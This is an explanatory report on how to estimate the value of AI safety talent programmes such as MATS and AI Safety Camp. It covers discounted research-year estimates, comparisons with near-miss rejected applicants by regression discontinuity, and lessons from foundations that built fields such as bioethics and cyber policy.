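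The estimates also don't account for recruits who make AI more powerful. The formula could give their work a negative relevance, but the published examples give research of little use to safety a relevance of zero, so a programme's estimated value would not fall if its graduates sped up AI.

### A research year now or in eight years

The 20% discount is based on the idea that a young field grows quickly, so early work has more influence. The modellers suggest that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers, had started a year earlier, it might have 20% more researchers today. They consider even 30% plausible and think the discount should be higher if advanced AI is coming soon.

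Others expect later safety research to be more valuable because they think the most useful work depends on more advanced models and better concepts. The modellers reply that existing models show some of the relevant problems, such as deception, and that benchmarks will remain useful for later systems.

This disagreement greatly affects the estimated value of students, who might finish a PhD in about eight years. At a 20% discount rate, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, one year today is worth only 0.23 of a year then. These two values differ by a factor of 26. The choice of rate barely affects the ranking of the professional programmes, because they all influence research immediately. Among student programmes, the group with PhD students ranks first at very high discount rates and joint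 last at very low ones.

A constant discount also poorly represents the possibility that AI takes over research at some point. If that happened in ten years, a professional who starts today would lose only 11% of their discounted value, because the model already gives little weight to later years, while a student who starts in eight years would lose 64%. If it happened in eight years, the student would contribute nothing.

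*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for research that humans won't have time to complete. AI systems could continue it later, and starting from a partly developed idea would leave less to their own judgement. A critic agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, since the same hours could go into work on current systems.

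**Slower progress.** *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research group Forethought, considers a scenario in which AI does not fully automate AI research until 2045. The safety community would then have 20 more years to understand the problem and build up resources, but might lack great opportunities to spend the money if the field became crowded. Crowding would be a reason to discount later work, though better understanding would count against doing so.

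Models of when to spend money also tend to favour acting early if advanced AI is near. In the simple model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade if advanced AI is only about a decade away, but nothing for the first 50 years if the median wait is 100 years. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also concludes that funders should probably spend more now. Its discount rate of 2% a year reflects the risk that a catastrophe unrelated to AI happens first, and one reader thought this was far too high. CAIS's 20% represents the influence lost by starting late, so the two rates measure different things.

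Two papers from October 2026 study timing in more detail, though neither deals with grants. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models pauses in AI development. In its main scenario, a one-month pause prevents the most harm at the start and makes things worse from about month 16. By then the existing model is already dangerous, and little later risk remains for new safety knowledge to reduce. But later pauses can prevent more harm than earlier ones if stronger models make safety research productive enough.

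A fixed 20% discount does not allow for researchers who could achieve more by starting later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives one reason this might happen. In its scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that always reserves 5% for safety research provides four times as much for that research after a year. Researchers whose experiments depend on computing power could then do more than if they had started earlier.

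### Other ways to value a safety career

A QARY estimate can shrink quickly as its assumptions change. In a discussion of Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp, the first estimate assumed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten full research years, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. A 20% annual discount reduced the ten years to about 4.5. Counting only the half of recruits who might become scientists lowered the result to about 75 QARYs, and a three-year delay before they started would halve it again, to roughly 38. That figure is not comparable with the student group's 140, because it assumes average ability and a relevance of 1. If the recruits worked on topics with a relevance of 10, it would be about 380.

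Some models directly estimate the reduction in catastrophic risk. In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, Jordan Taylor assumed a 10% chance that the whole field averts a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided that by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected that this gives the average contribution, whereas someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person adds. If 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, the next person adds less than the average.

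*Microdooms averted by working on AI Safety* allows for such diminishing returns. It assumes that a field of 100,000 people would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, and estimates that one extra career averts 49 microdooms, or lowers the risk by 49 in a million. A logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of the field reduces the risk by the same amount, gives almost the same result for a field of 350 people, but only about 17 microdooms for a field of 1,000. Another version assumes that 10% of people account for 90% of the impact, so the average person in the top tenth achieves 81 times as much as the average person outside it.

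In 2026 a first-year university student published a calculator that expresses the value of a safety career in donations to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. It counts work only until human-level AI arrives, instead of discounting 60 years of work. Someone who graduates in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years, equivalent to 1.7 years of an average researcher's work after adjusting for inexperience. The student concluded that such a career was worth about as much as giving $5.1 million a year.

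The calculation used a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe, which the student attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could not remember where the lower figure came from. He or she now endorses the post only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply. The result is roughly proportional to this probability, so using 25% would raise the $5.1 million to about $170 million a year.

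80,000 Hours has also measured its impact in additional years of work on important problems, but relying less on averages. It expected a few people to account for most of the benefit, so it looked for the most valuable career changes and studied each one, often by interviewing the person and others who could assess their work. It then estimated the value of a random sample of the remaining changes for comparison. This takes more work than applying one set of weights to everyone, but it replaces some guesses about averages with evidence about particular careers.

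Evaluators have built similar units for work that does not train researchers. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch compared AI safety videos by multiplying viewing time by weights for audience quality, message fidelity and message alignment. *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* praises the three weights but argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. With equal weights, someone who watches for ten hours and does nothing counts 60 times as much as someone who watches for ten minutes and applies for a fellowship.

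## Comparing participants with applicants who were turned down

Every estimate in research years includes a guess about what participants would have done without the programme. An evaluator can replace part of that guess with data by tracking the careers of near-miss applicants, whose scores fell just below the admission threshold. These applicants probably had much the same skills and interests as those who were barely admitted. If the two groups' careers later diverge, that is better evidence of the programme's effect than participants' own opinions.

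### The audit of 17 programmes

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, looked for such comparisons in her 2026 audit of talent programmes. She used AI to find what each programme had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| Published information | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
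| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats beside the main result | 2 |

Every programme that discussed its counterfactual impact had only asked participants about it. But according to Thomas-Walters, all 17 programmes score applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they need to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed out.

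The audit covers only what programmes publish, so some may have tracked their rejected applicants without publishing the results. It also counts Kairos and two of its programmes separately, so the 17 entries represent at most 15 organisations.

Thomas-Walters asks whether each person placed would have entered the field anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. A placement makes the field larger or better only if the answer to both questions is no. Suppose 100 alumni have jobs in AI safety, and 60 of them would have entered the field anyway. If employers would have filled 30 of the other 40 jobs equally well, the programme added the work of 10 people.

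Following rejected applicants helps answer the first question, but only employers can answer the second, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on it. The closest attempt she found was by 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting cases in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done without the successful candidate. The answers would probably differ by role, since the shortage of senior people seems worse than the shortage of junior researchers.

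AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The evaluators, Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, estimated that the camp had redirected 7.9% of the participants they traced. Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication.

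The assessment has no comparison group. It leaves out people with earlier research experience, so established researchers aren't counted as the camp's successes, but a participant with no publications may still have been about to start research. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. They put the cost per new researcher at between $6,000 and $60,000, a tenfold range that comes from a fivefold range in the camp's budget and a twofold range in its success rate. If half of the new researchers would have entered the field anyway, both figures would double.

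Thomas-Walters noticed that the camp, which had never had a grant from a major funder, published more about its impact than programmes with tens of millions of dollars. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp had commissioned the report because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. If he is right, funders could get more evaluations by making them a condition of large grants.

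ML4Good was not among the 17, but the audit prompted it to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment reports the response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after it ran the camps but before it surveyed alumni. It had no comparison group either, but said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

Comparing the two groups by survey may be difficult. Before a camp starts, ML4Good asks participants to commit to answering questions afterwards. Rejected applicants make no such commitment, so ML4Good might hear from most participants but few of the applicants it narrowly rejected. Searching public records for both groups would treat them more equally.

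### How regression discontinuity works

Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below an admission threshold while allowing for the fact that higher-scoring applicants tend to do better anyway. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. An evaluator would take these steps:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at the data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publication as a second measure.
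2. Collect the scores of accepted and rejected applicants.
3. Find out what both groups are doing, using the same method for each. The person who classifies the jobs should not know who got in.
4. Plot the share working in AI safety at each score, and fit one line to the results below 70 and another to those above it.
5. Measure the vertical gap between the two lines at 70.

In a hypothetical example, the share rises steadily from 30% among people who scored 60 to 40% among those just under the threshold of 70. It jumps to 55% at the threshold and rises to 65% at a score of 80. If applicants are spread evenly across scores, the average is 35% for the rejected group and 60% for the accepted group. A simple comparison would put the fellowship's effect at 25 percentage points. But ten of those points reflect the higher scores of the people it accepted, and only the 15-point jump at the threshold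 is evidence of an effect.

The evaluator can estimate the jump with a single equation:

Y = a + τD + b(X − 70) + error

Y is 1 for applicants who work in AI safety and 0 for those who don't. X is the application score, and D is 1 for applicants who got in and 0 for those who were turned down. The slope b is how much the probability of working in AI safety rises with each extra point, and τ is the jump in that probability at the admission cutoff. In the example, a is 0.40, b is 0.01 and τ is 0.15.

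Some accepted applicants turn down their places. If 80% of those just above the threshold attend and nobody below it does, a 12-percentage-point jump in employment at the threshold implies a 15-point effect on those who attended.

The method fails if reviewers can move a favourite from 69 to 71, because accepted and rejected applicants then differ in ways the scores don't reflect. An unusually large number of scores of 70 or 71 would be a warning sign.

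Thomas-Walters argues that small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in ability. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average". In an unsigned analysis of its own selection data, MATS (2026) found that the contents of applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped to predict who got in but not how well they did. These percentages probably understate how informative applications are, because they cover only the people MATS accepted. Even so, they suggest that applicants who score 69 and 71 are nearly interchangeable.

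About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and roughly the top 600 on a composite score reached the final stage. Each mentor's research stream then ranked its own applicants, and about 120 received offers. An evaluator would do better to compare the last people each stream accepted with the next on its list than to compare applicants just above and below the cut-off at 600. That cut-off is sharp, but MATS found that the streams almost never ranked people from the bottom tenths of the 600, so clearing it made almost no difference to anyone's chance of a place. MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list, and those who never got a place would be a natural comparison group.

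A member of ML4Good's staff objected that some programmes don't have an arbitrary threshold. Such a programme takes 15 people if 15 applicants meet its standard, and would take 25 if 25 did. The staff member still expected the 15th and 16th candidates to be very similar. The method works for these programmes too, provided reviewers score applicants before deciding who passes.

Evaluators without usable scores can compare changes over time instead. For a 2024 study, Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed people who attended EAGx conferences, regional meetings of the effective altruism movement, and used difference-in-differences. With this method, if attendees' volunteering rises by three hours a month while a comparison group's rises by two, the estimated effect of the conference is one hour. Lasting differences between the groups don't affect the estimate, but people may attend because their interest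 is already growing, in which case some of the extra hour would have happened without the conference. Thomas-Walters points out that the conferences had an admissions process that the study could have used.

### How many applicants a study needs

Most programmes are too small to evaluate in this way on their own. Even in a simple randomised trial, where a lottery decides who gets in, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

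n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people working in the field without the programme, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 40% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 people per group.

| Share in the field without the programme | With the programme | People needed in each group |
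|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 60 |
| 40% | 55% | 170 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,530 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. A discontinuity study needs still more, because the evaluator has to estimate the slope as well as the jump, and a steep slope can look like a jump. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the threshold, the sample must be four times as large, so detecting the 15-point effect would take about 680 people on each side.

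LASR Labs, one of the research programmes in the audit, takes 12 to 16 people per round. At 15 per round, it would need 12 rounds to reach 170 participants, even if all of them had scored close to the threshold.

Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling data across programmes. The programmes can use different scoring systems, because the evaluator can measure each applicant's distance from the threshold in their own round. If a quarter of the 2,000 to 2,500 people due to graduate from technical fellowships in 2026 had scored near the threshold, one year would supply 500 to 625 people on the accepted side, close to the 680. But a pooled study gives an average, so if one fellowship were excellent and another useless, it could show a moderately good result without identifying either.

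One reader of the audit worried that a small study would fail to find an effect and lead people to conclude that a programme didn't work. Suppose a trial with 50 people per group found that 55% of participants and 40% of those turned down were working in the field. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −4 to +34 points. A funder could rule out a very large negative effect, but not much else. Another reader pointed out that such a result can still improve a decision if the funder combines it with what it already believed instead of treating it as a pass or fail.

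Collecting the data need not cost much. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. At that price, 1,360 replies would cost $68,000, about 0.1% of the $70 million or more that Thomas-Walters estimates has gone into these programmes. An analyst's time would be extra. Programmes collected applicants' scores for another purpose, so they would also need past applicants' consent or a documented legal basis to use the scores in research. For future rounds, she recommends adding a consent box to the application form.

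### Near-misses who find another way in

Rejected applicants may reapply or join another programme while an evaluator waits for results. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* advises programmes to encourage people to apply to the next cohort or to direct them to a more suitable programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends sending those who need more skills to less advanced fellowships. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 26%, had applied before.

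Applicants who were narrowly turned down may benefit from attending another fellowship later, but the comparison then understates the first fellowship's effect. Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of working in the field from 40% to 55%, and a third of the rejected group later attend an equally good one. The rejected group's rate rises to 45%, so the measured effect falls from 15 percentage points to 10. A randomised trial would then need about 390 people per group instead of 170 to detect the effect.

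The ten-point figure shows what one fellowship adds while the others are still running, which is relevant to whether that fellowship should grow. A funder deciding whether fellowships are worth having at all would want the 15-point figure. To estimate it, an evaluator could record who attended another programme and adjust for that. Simply deleting those people could bias the estimate, because the most determined of the applicants who narrowly missed out are probably the most likely to try again.

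Competition for jobs has the opposite effect. If 100 participants and 100 near-misses compete for 80 jobs, each group might get 40 without the fellowship. With it, participants might get 50 and near-misses 30. Comparing the groups would then show a 20-percentage-point effect, even though 80 people have jobs in the field either way. To notice this, an evaluator needs to know whom employers would otherwise have hired, which is Thomas-Walters's second question.

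### Objections to the comparison

In reply to the audit, Kidd said that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and does not claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. He has also argued that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. He says many rejected applicants are strong researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. In an earlier survey, 10% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

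Thomas-Walters answered that speed might be easier to measure than conversion, because an evaluator can compare how long each group took to find a first job in the field. If a programme only helps people enter the field sooner, the gap between the groups in the share working there should eventually close. If that gap is 15 points at six months and shrinks steadily to zero at 24 months, participants have done about 11 more years of work per 100 people between those two points. A study that compared the groups only at 24 months would find no effect.

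The ML4Good staff member raised a harder problem. The organisation runs a camp mostly for its three best participants, who may often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study leaves those three out because it compares the 15th candidate with the 16th.

Thomas-Walters agreed that the method estimates an effect only near the threshold. That helps a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily whether it should exist. She added that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make its largest difference for applicants near the threshold. This is plausible if the effect is measured by whether people enter the field, but the programme's value also depends on how much their work is worth. For example, a camp might get three exceptional people started six months earlier, even though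 all three would have entered the field anyway. If each does as much good as 20 ordinary researchers, the camp has added the equivalent of 30 years of an ordinary researcher's work.

**Screening.** Employers can take admission to a selective fellowship as a sign that someone is promising, which may save them from having to assess that themselves. Thomas-Walters accepted this as a real benefit and suggested asking hiring managers what a similar search would have cost them. In a near-miss study, however, a participant may get a job because of the fellowship's name while an equally able applicant who just missed admission does not. That difference would count as an effect of the fellowship even if the participant had learned nothing, and a funder could mistake it for evidence of good teaching.

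Some commenters wanted MATS to choose among its best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that advanced AI may arrive within a few years, so accepting even slightly weaker fellows could be a real loss, and that it typically takes people another six to 18 months to found an organisation or lead a team. Mentors also volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and some might leave if MATS forced them to accept people they had not chosen. Kidd did think a trial would have some benefits, including a better idea of how fellowships compare with academic grants.

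Thomas-Walters replied that urgency supports her proposal. A study of past applicants doesn't change any cohort or require a mentor to take an unwanted fellow, and older cohorts can be studied without further waiting. A critic of retrospective studies warned that a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was flattering. Programmes could prevent this by publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone opens the data.

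A limited lottery would avoid some of the problems Kidd raised. A fellowship with 120 places could admit its 90 best applicants as usual, then draw 30 more at random from the next 60. Each round would give 30 people admitted by lottery and 30 turned down, so six rounds would supply the 170 per group needed to detect a 15-point effect. However, mentors would have to accept any of the 60, and the result would still apply only to borderline candidates.

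One commenter thought a lottery could be fair if the programme explained the rules in advance, and suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had met the standard. The certificate would compensate them, but it would also give them some of the credibility with employers that participants gain, so the trial would mostly measure the value of attending.

### Evaluations that funders keep private

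Kidd also told Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. If so, the biggest funder may know much more than the audit found. Outsiders can't tell whether any of those investigations followed rejected applicants or relied on the same alumni surveys that MATS publishes.

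Thomas-Walters asked Coefficient to release them so that programmes could learn from one another. Another commenter, who had tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety projects for Manifund, wanted Coefficient to at least publish its internal calculations for grants above $10 million. Applicants and other donors would also benefit, because many of them now rely on Coefficient's grant renewals as evidence that a programme works.

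Kidd says he would prefer an independent evaluation by a capable team, and would fund an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety if that were not a conflict of interest. He doubts that general evaluators could do it, because they would need to judge which research reduces catastrophic risk, and the visible results may mislead them. His critics answered that a funder must already have some idea of a good outcome and could write it down before a study begins. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different parts of an evaluation. Finding out whether rejected applicants work at safety organisations takes much less expertise than deciding whether an alumnus's research is valuable, yet the audit found that nobody had published even this simpler information.

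In a comment on David Bernard's forum page, a member of a Coefficient team recalls that the team spent part of its time trying to improve Coefficient's evaluation methods. The leaders of Coefficient's work on catastrophic risk decided that the arrangement was not on track to answer their most important questions, and that its staff could do more good elsewhere. Coefficient has also said it was considering an internal project to help programmes agree on clearer standards for tracking outcomes.

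### What comparisons with rejected applicants have found

Leaf, which runs programmes on high-impact careers for teenagers, has already compared the applicants it accepted with those it narrowly rejected. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, by its managing director, describes a three-month follow-up of Leaf's 2023 residential fellowship, which received 755 applications. The analysis adjusted for differences between the groups and found some positive changes, but fewer than the managing director had hoped for given the cost. Leaf published no effect sizes, and three months is too soon to see which careers 16-year-olds will pursue.

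The result nevertheless led Leaf's managing director to put residential programmes aside indefinitely and expand the online fellowships, which cost about £250 per participant who completed the full programme. The evidence for the fellowships was weaker because it came mostly from application numbers and participants' own reports. Without a similar comparison, Leaf can't be sure that the online programmes do better than the one it dropped.

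Research funders have much larger samples. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines early-career grants in the Netherlands. Applicants just above the funding threshold received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it, although their review scores were almost identical. In *Inequality in science funding* (2018), Bol adds that applicants who narrowly won grants from 2000 to 2008 were 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018 than those who narrowly missed out.

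These large effects on careers do not necessarily mean that the grants improved science. A university with one open professorship will fill it with one person, whichever applicant it appoints. To show that the grants improved research, a study would have to find that the winners did better work than the near-misses would have done with the same money.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a much larger replication, found a smaller advantage across 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won a grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among the 1,699 closest to the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%. The replication attributes about three points of the 11-point gap among all early-career applicants to the first grant and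 the rest to differences between the applicants. It estimates a probability of about 91% that the effect near the threshold was positive.

If AI safety fellowships resembled these grants, most of the gap between accepted and rejected applicants would be a selection effect. The analogy is loose, because a fellowship provides training and mentors as well as money, but it shows how misleading a simple comparison of the two groups can be.

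The first grant seems to have worked mainly by encouraging people to apply again. In the replication's model, 36% of funded applicants of average quality had applied again after five years, compared with 29% of unfunded ones, and earlier funding did not improve their review scores. This suggests another problem for studies of fellowships. If rejection discourages people from trying again, part of the measured effect is harm to applicants who narrowly missed out and who might have continued if the fellowship had never existed.

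The replication also examined a claim that early failure makes researchers better. Among applicants near the threshold who later reapplied, those who had missed the first grant were cited more. But the difference disappeared when the analysis included people who never reapplied, probably because unsuccessful applicants reapplied mainly if their work was going well. Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025) nevertheless gave the higher citations as a reason to encourage near-miss applicants to try again. An evaluator of AI safety fellowships would make a similar mistake by tracing only the rejected applicants still visible in the field.

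Two studies look at NIH awards that are closer to training programmes. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used the scores of applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1980 and 2000, and found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. That is a useful gain, but it would be hard to detect in a cohort of 30, where a single prolific researcher could produce several papers.

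Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness found a larger effect on careers in the NIH Associate Training Program, which gave young doctors research experience. They followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975, during the Vietnam War. Participants were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job after training as similar applicants who passed the first screening but did not get in. They also published more, were cited more and won more grant money.

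The three economists had no sharp threshold, so they matched the groups on recorded characteristics. The scientists who chose the trainees may have noticed ambition or talent that the records left out. If so, some of the doubling is a selection effect. The doctors also trained for much longer than the ten weeks of a MATS fellowship. Applicants who were turned down had few comparable routes into research, whereas someone who narrowly misses an AI safety fellowship can apply to another within months.

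## What foundations learned from building other research fields

A comparison with near-miss applicants can show whether a fellowship changed people's careers, but not whether those people went on to form a field, meaning a community that shares problems and methods, trains its own successors and can raise money from more than one donor. Foundations have tried for decades to build such communities in medicine, law and public policy, and some have paid outsiders to check the results.

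### Signs that a field has formed

Evaluators have no single test for this, so they look at several indicators together.

| Indicator | What an increase may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New authors | People outside the founding group have taken up the subject | Researchers may relabel existing work to win grants |
| Citations across disciplines | Researchers use results from outside their own specialty | A few review articles can account for most of them |
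| Journals | There are enough papers and reviewers for a specialist publication | A funder can pay for a journal that few people read |
| Faculty posts | Universities expect to teach the subject for decades | A donor may have paid for the post |
| Funding from others | Other donors or governments think the work is worth paying for | Outside events may have attracted them |
| Use by practitioners | Doctors, engineers or officials act on the results | Much of it is informal and leaves no record |

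The indicators also change at different speeds. New authors can appear within a few years, but a university may take a decade to create a permanent post, so a funder that stops after five years will see only the early signs.

The James Irvine Foundation commissioned a widely used checklist from the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits and foundations. *The Strong Field Framework* (2009) divides a field's strength into five parts: shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding and supporting policy. Funders can use it to find where a field is weak, for example if there is plenty of research but no agreed training for practitioners. It doesn't help them determine who strengthened the field.

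Evaluators need to observe a field more than once. Evaluators of the Strong Field Project, a five-year programme, interviewed hundreds of people in five waves, surveyed professional networks repeatedly and questioned leaders from outside the programme, according to AEA365, a blog for evaluators. Early interviews record the starting point, so evaluators don't have to rely on what people remember years later.

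Bridgespan (2026) describes a similar study of early mathematics education for the Heising-Simons Foundation. The evaluators asked what had changed in the field between 2011 and 2023, and then how the foundation had contributed. Contribution is easier to show than counterfactual impact, because a foundation contributes whenever its grantees do useful work, even if another donor would have funded that work.

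### Eight histories of early field growth

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed eight fields and movements for Open Philanthropy, partly to guide its grants on AI risk. He chose cases that resembled the field of AI risk as it was in mid-2016 and that had helpful historical sources. Two concerned medicine (bioethics and American geriatrics), two were speculative technologies (molecular nanotechnology and cryonics), and four were movements (environmentalism, animal advocacy, neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement).

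Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. From the late 1960s, the Rockefeller Foundation and other donors funded the Hastings Center, which ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation funded a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. He estimates that $10 million to $20 million from these early funders probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and many instructors taught from books by bioethicists.

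The donors were also lucky. The historian Robert Baker argues that American doctors' organisations had largely stopped making authoritative statements on ethics, so courts and officials turned to bioethicists when heart transplants and research scandals raised new questions. European medical societies faced the same technologies but kept their authority, and bioethicists there had less influence. If Baker is right, the same grants would have achieved much less in a country where doctors already led the debate.

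By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million in geriatrics, the medical care of old people. The grants funded research, new centres and the training of doctors, nurses and social workers. The foundation also worked with grantees to get questions about geriatrics into licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without Hartford, but he finds it hard to judge how efficiently the foundation spent its money.

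The John M. Olin Foundation was for decades the main donor to **law and economics**, the branch of legal scholarship that uses economics to analyse legal rules. Much of the field's early growth came from one organiser, Henry Manne, who ran courses for professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also set up a fellowship that helped economists get law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic posts.

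Other conservative legal projects did badly at first. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz told donors that the regional law firms they supported depended too much on local businesses, and advised them to invest in universities and long-term ideas. Many donors followed his advice, and a second generation of firms won more important cases. The political scientist Steven Teles concludes that successful donors made many bets, learned from the results, and relied more on their own judgement of people than on numerical measures. His conclusion supports AI safety grantmakers who distrust scoring sheets, but the donors changed course because Horowitz wrote and circulated a blunt assessment of what they were funding.

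Environmentalism grew with less direction from large donors. The Sierra Club's membership rose from 16,500 in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985, mostly through small supporters. Foundations did, however, give many new organisations their initial funding. Environmental groups had almost no part in passing the 1969 law that later let them sue federal agencies over inadequate environmental assessments. An evaluator would have been wrong to credit their donors with the law, even though the groups later used it very effectively.

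Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, grew very slowly despite support from philanthropists. Advocates of both sought public attention before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. Muehlhauser warns that doubts about whether the technologies could work might entirely explain the slow growth, so these cases may not show that a young field should do research before seeking publicity.

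His main conclusion is that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, often work. He says that he skimmed many of his sources and wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he considers his impressions of every field except bioethics especially likely to be mistaken. Even for bioethics, he found it hard to tell how much difference the donors had made.

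### Hewlett's ten years in cyber policy

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation started its Cyber Initiative in 2014 and planned from the start to end it. It wanted more people who understood both technology and policy and could advise governments on subjects such as encryption, surveillance and internet governance. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) puts total spending at $163.6 million over ten years, including $157 million in 344 grants. The foundation intended the money to build strong institutions, train new experts, and help journalists and officials understand cyber issues.

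Camber Collective's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), the first outside evaluation, came early and drew on confidential interviews with more than 30 people, about half of them grantees. At the time, grants of $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley made up about 70% of the money Hewlett had approved. More than half of the interviewees, including many academics, doubted that universities would produce work policymakers could use. Every former policymaker interviewed had deep reservations about most academic research on cyber issues, and several said they wouldn't have had time to read it anyway.

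Faculty posts were a problem too. A respected expert at one of the three universities told the consultants that he would never advise a student to follow his path. He had done the kind of work Hewlett wanted, but could not get tenure because no department covered it.

Smaller grants seemed to do better. Harvard's Berkman Center spent about $500,000 on long private meetings between academics, activists, companies and intelligence officials, which led to an influential report on encryption. Interviewees also praised fellowships that placed technical experts in government. But Camber Collective acknowledged that shorter grants show results sooner. Nearly half of the network-building grants were less than a year old, and half had not yet produced a written report. In 2016 it was too early to tell whether a student who began a new degree in 2015 would have a useful career.

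In November 2017 the Hewlett Foundation renewed the programme at $10 million a year until 2023. It also moved its think-tank funding towards larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer organisations, as the consultants had encouraged.

Informing Change began the final evaluation in summer 2022, using documents, earlier surveys and interviews with Hewlett's staff, consultants, grantees and fellow funders. Enrolment in cyber programmes had risen at the universities Hewlett supported, and other universities had started their own programmes. New think tanks had hired researchers, some of whom later took government jobs. Journalists covered the subject more knowledgeably. But employers' demand for cyber policy graduates was still low, and grantees thought the divide between technical and policy experts had narrowed but still existed.

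The evaluators concluded that Hewlett had significantly affected the field. However, they had no comparison field, and most of the people they interviewed had received Hewlett's money, worked for the foundation or helped to run the programme. Their evidence is fairly good on what changed but much weaker on what would have happened without Hewlett. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation says its grants both created the surge of interest in cyber policy and benefited from it.

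Hewlett's board had renewed the programme a year early because of major data breaches and growing threats to democratic institutions. Those events clearly also caused some of the interest, and would have drawn students, reporters and governments to the subject even if Hewlett had never made a grant.

Finding other donors was difficult. In 2016 several effective grantees had already said they could not continue at the same scale for long without new funders. Some people told Informing Change that Hewlett's large early grants might have discouraged other donors by making their money seem unnecessary. AI safety could have the same problem, because one funder provides about 70% of its money.

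The final evaluation appeared about two months before the programme ended, so the evaluators could only predict what would happen afterwards. They expected the university programmes to continue but were unsure whether the think tanks had enough money to survive.

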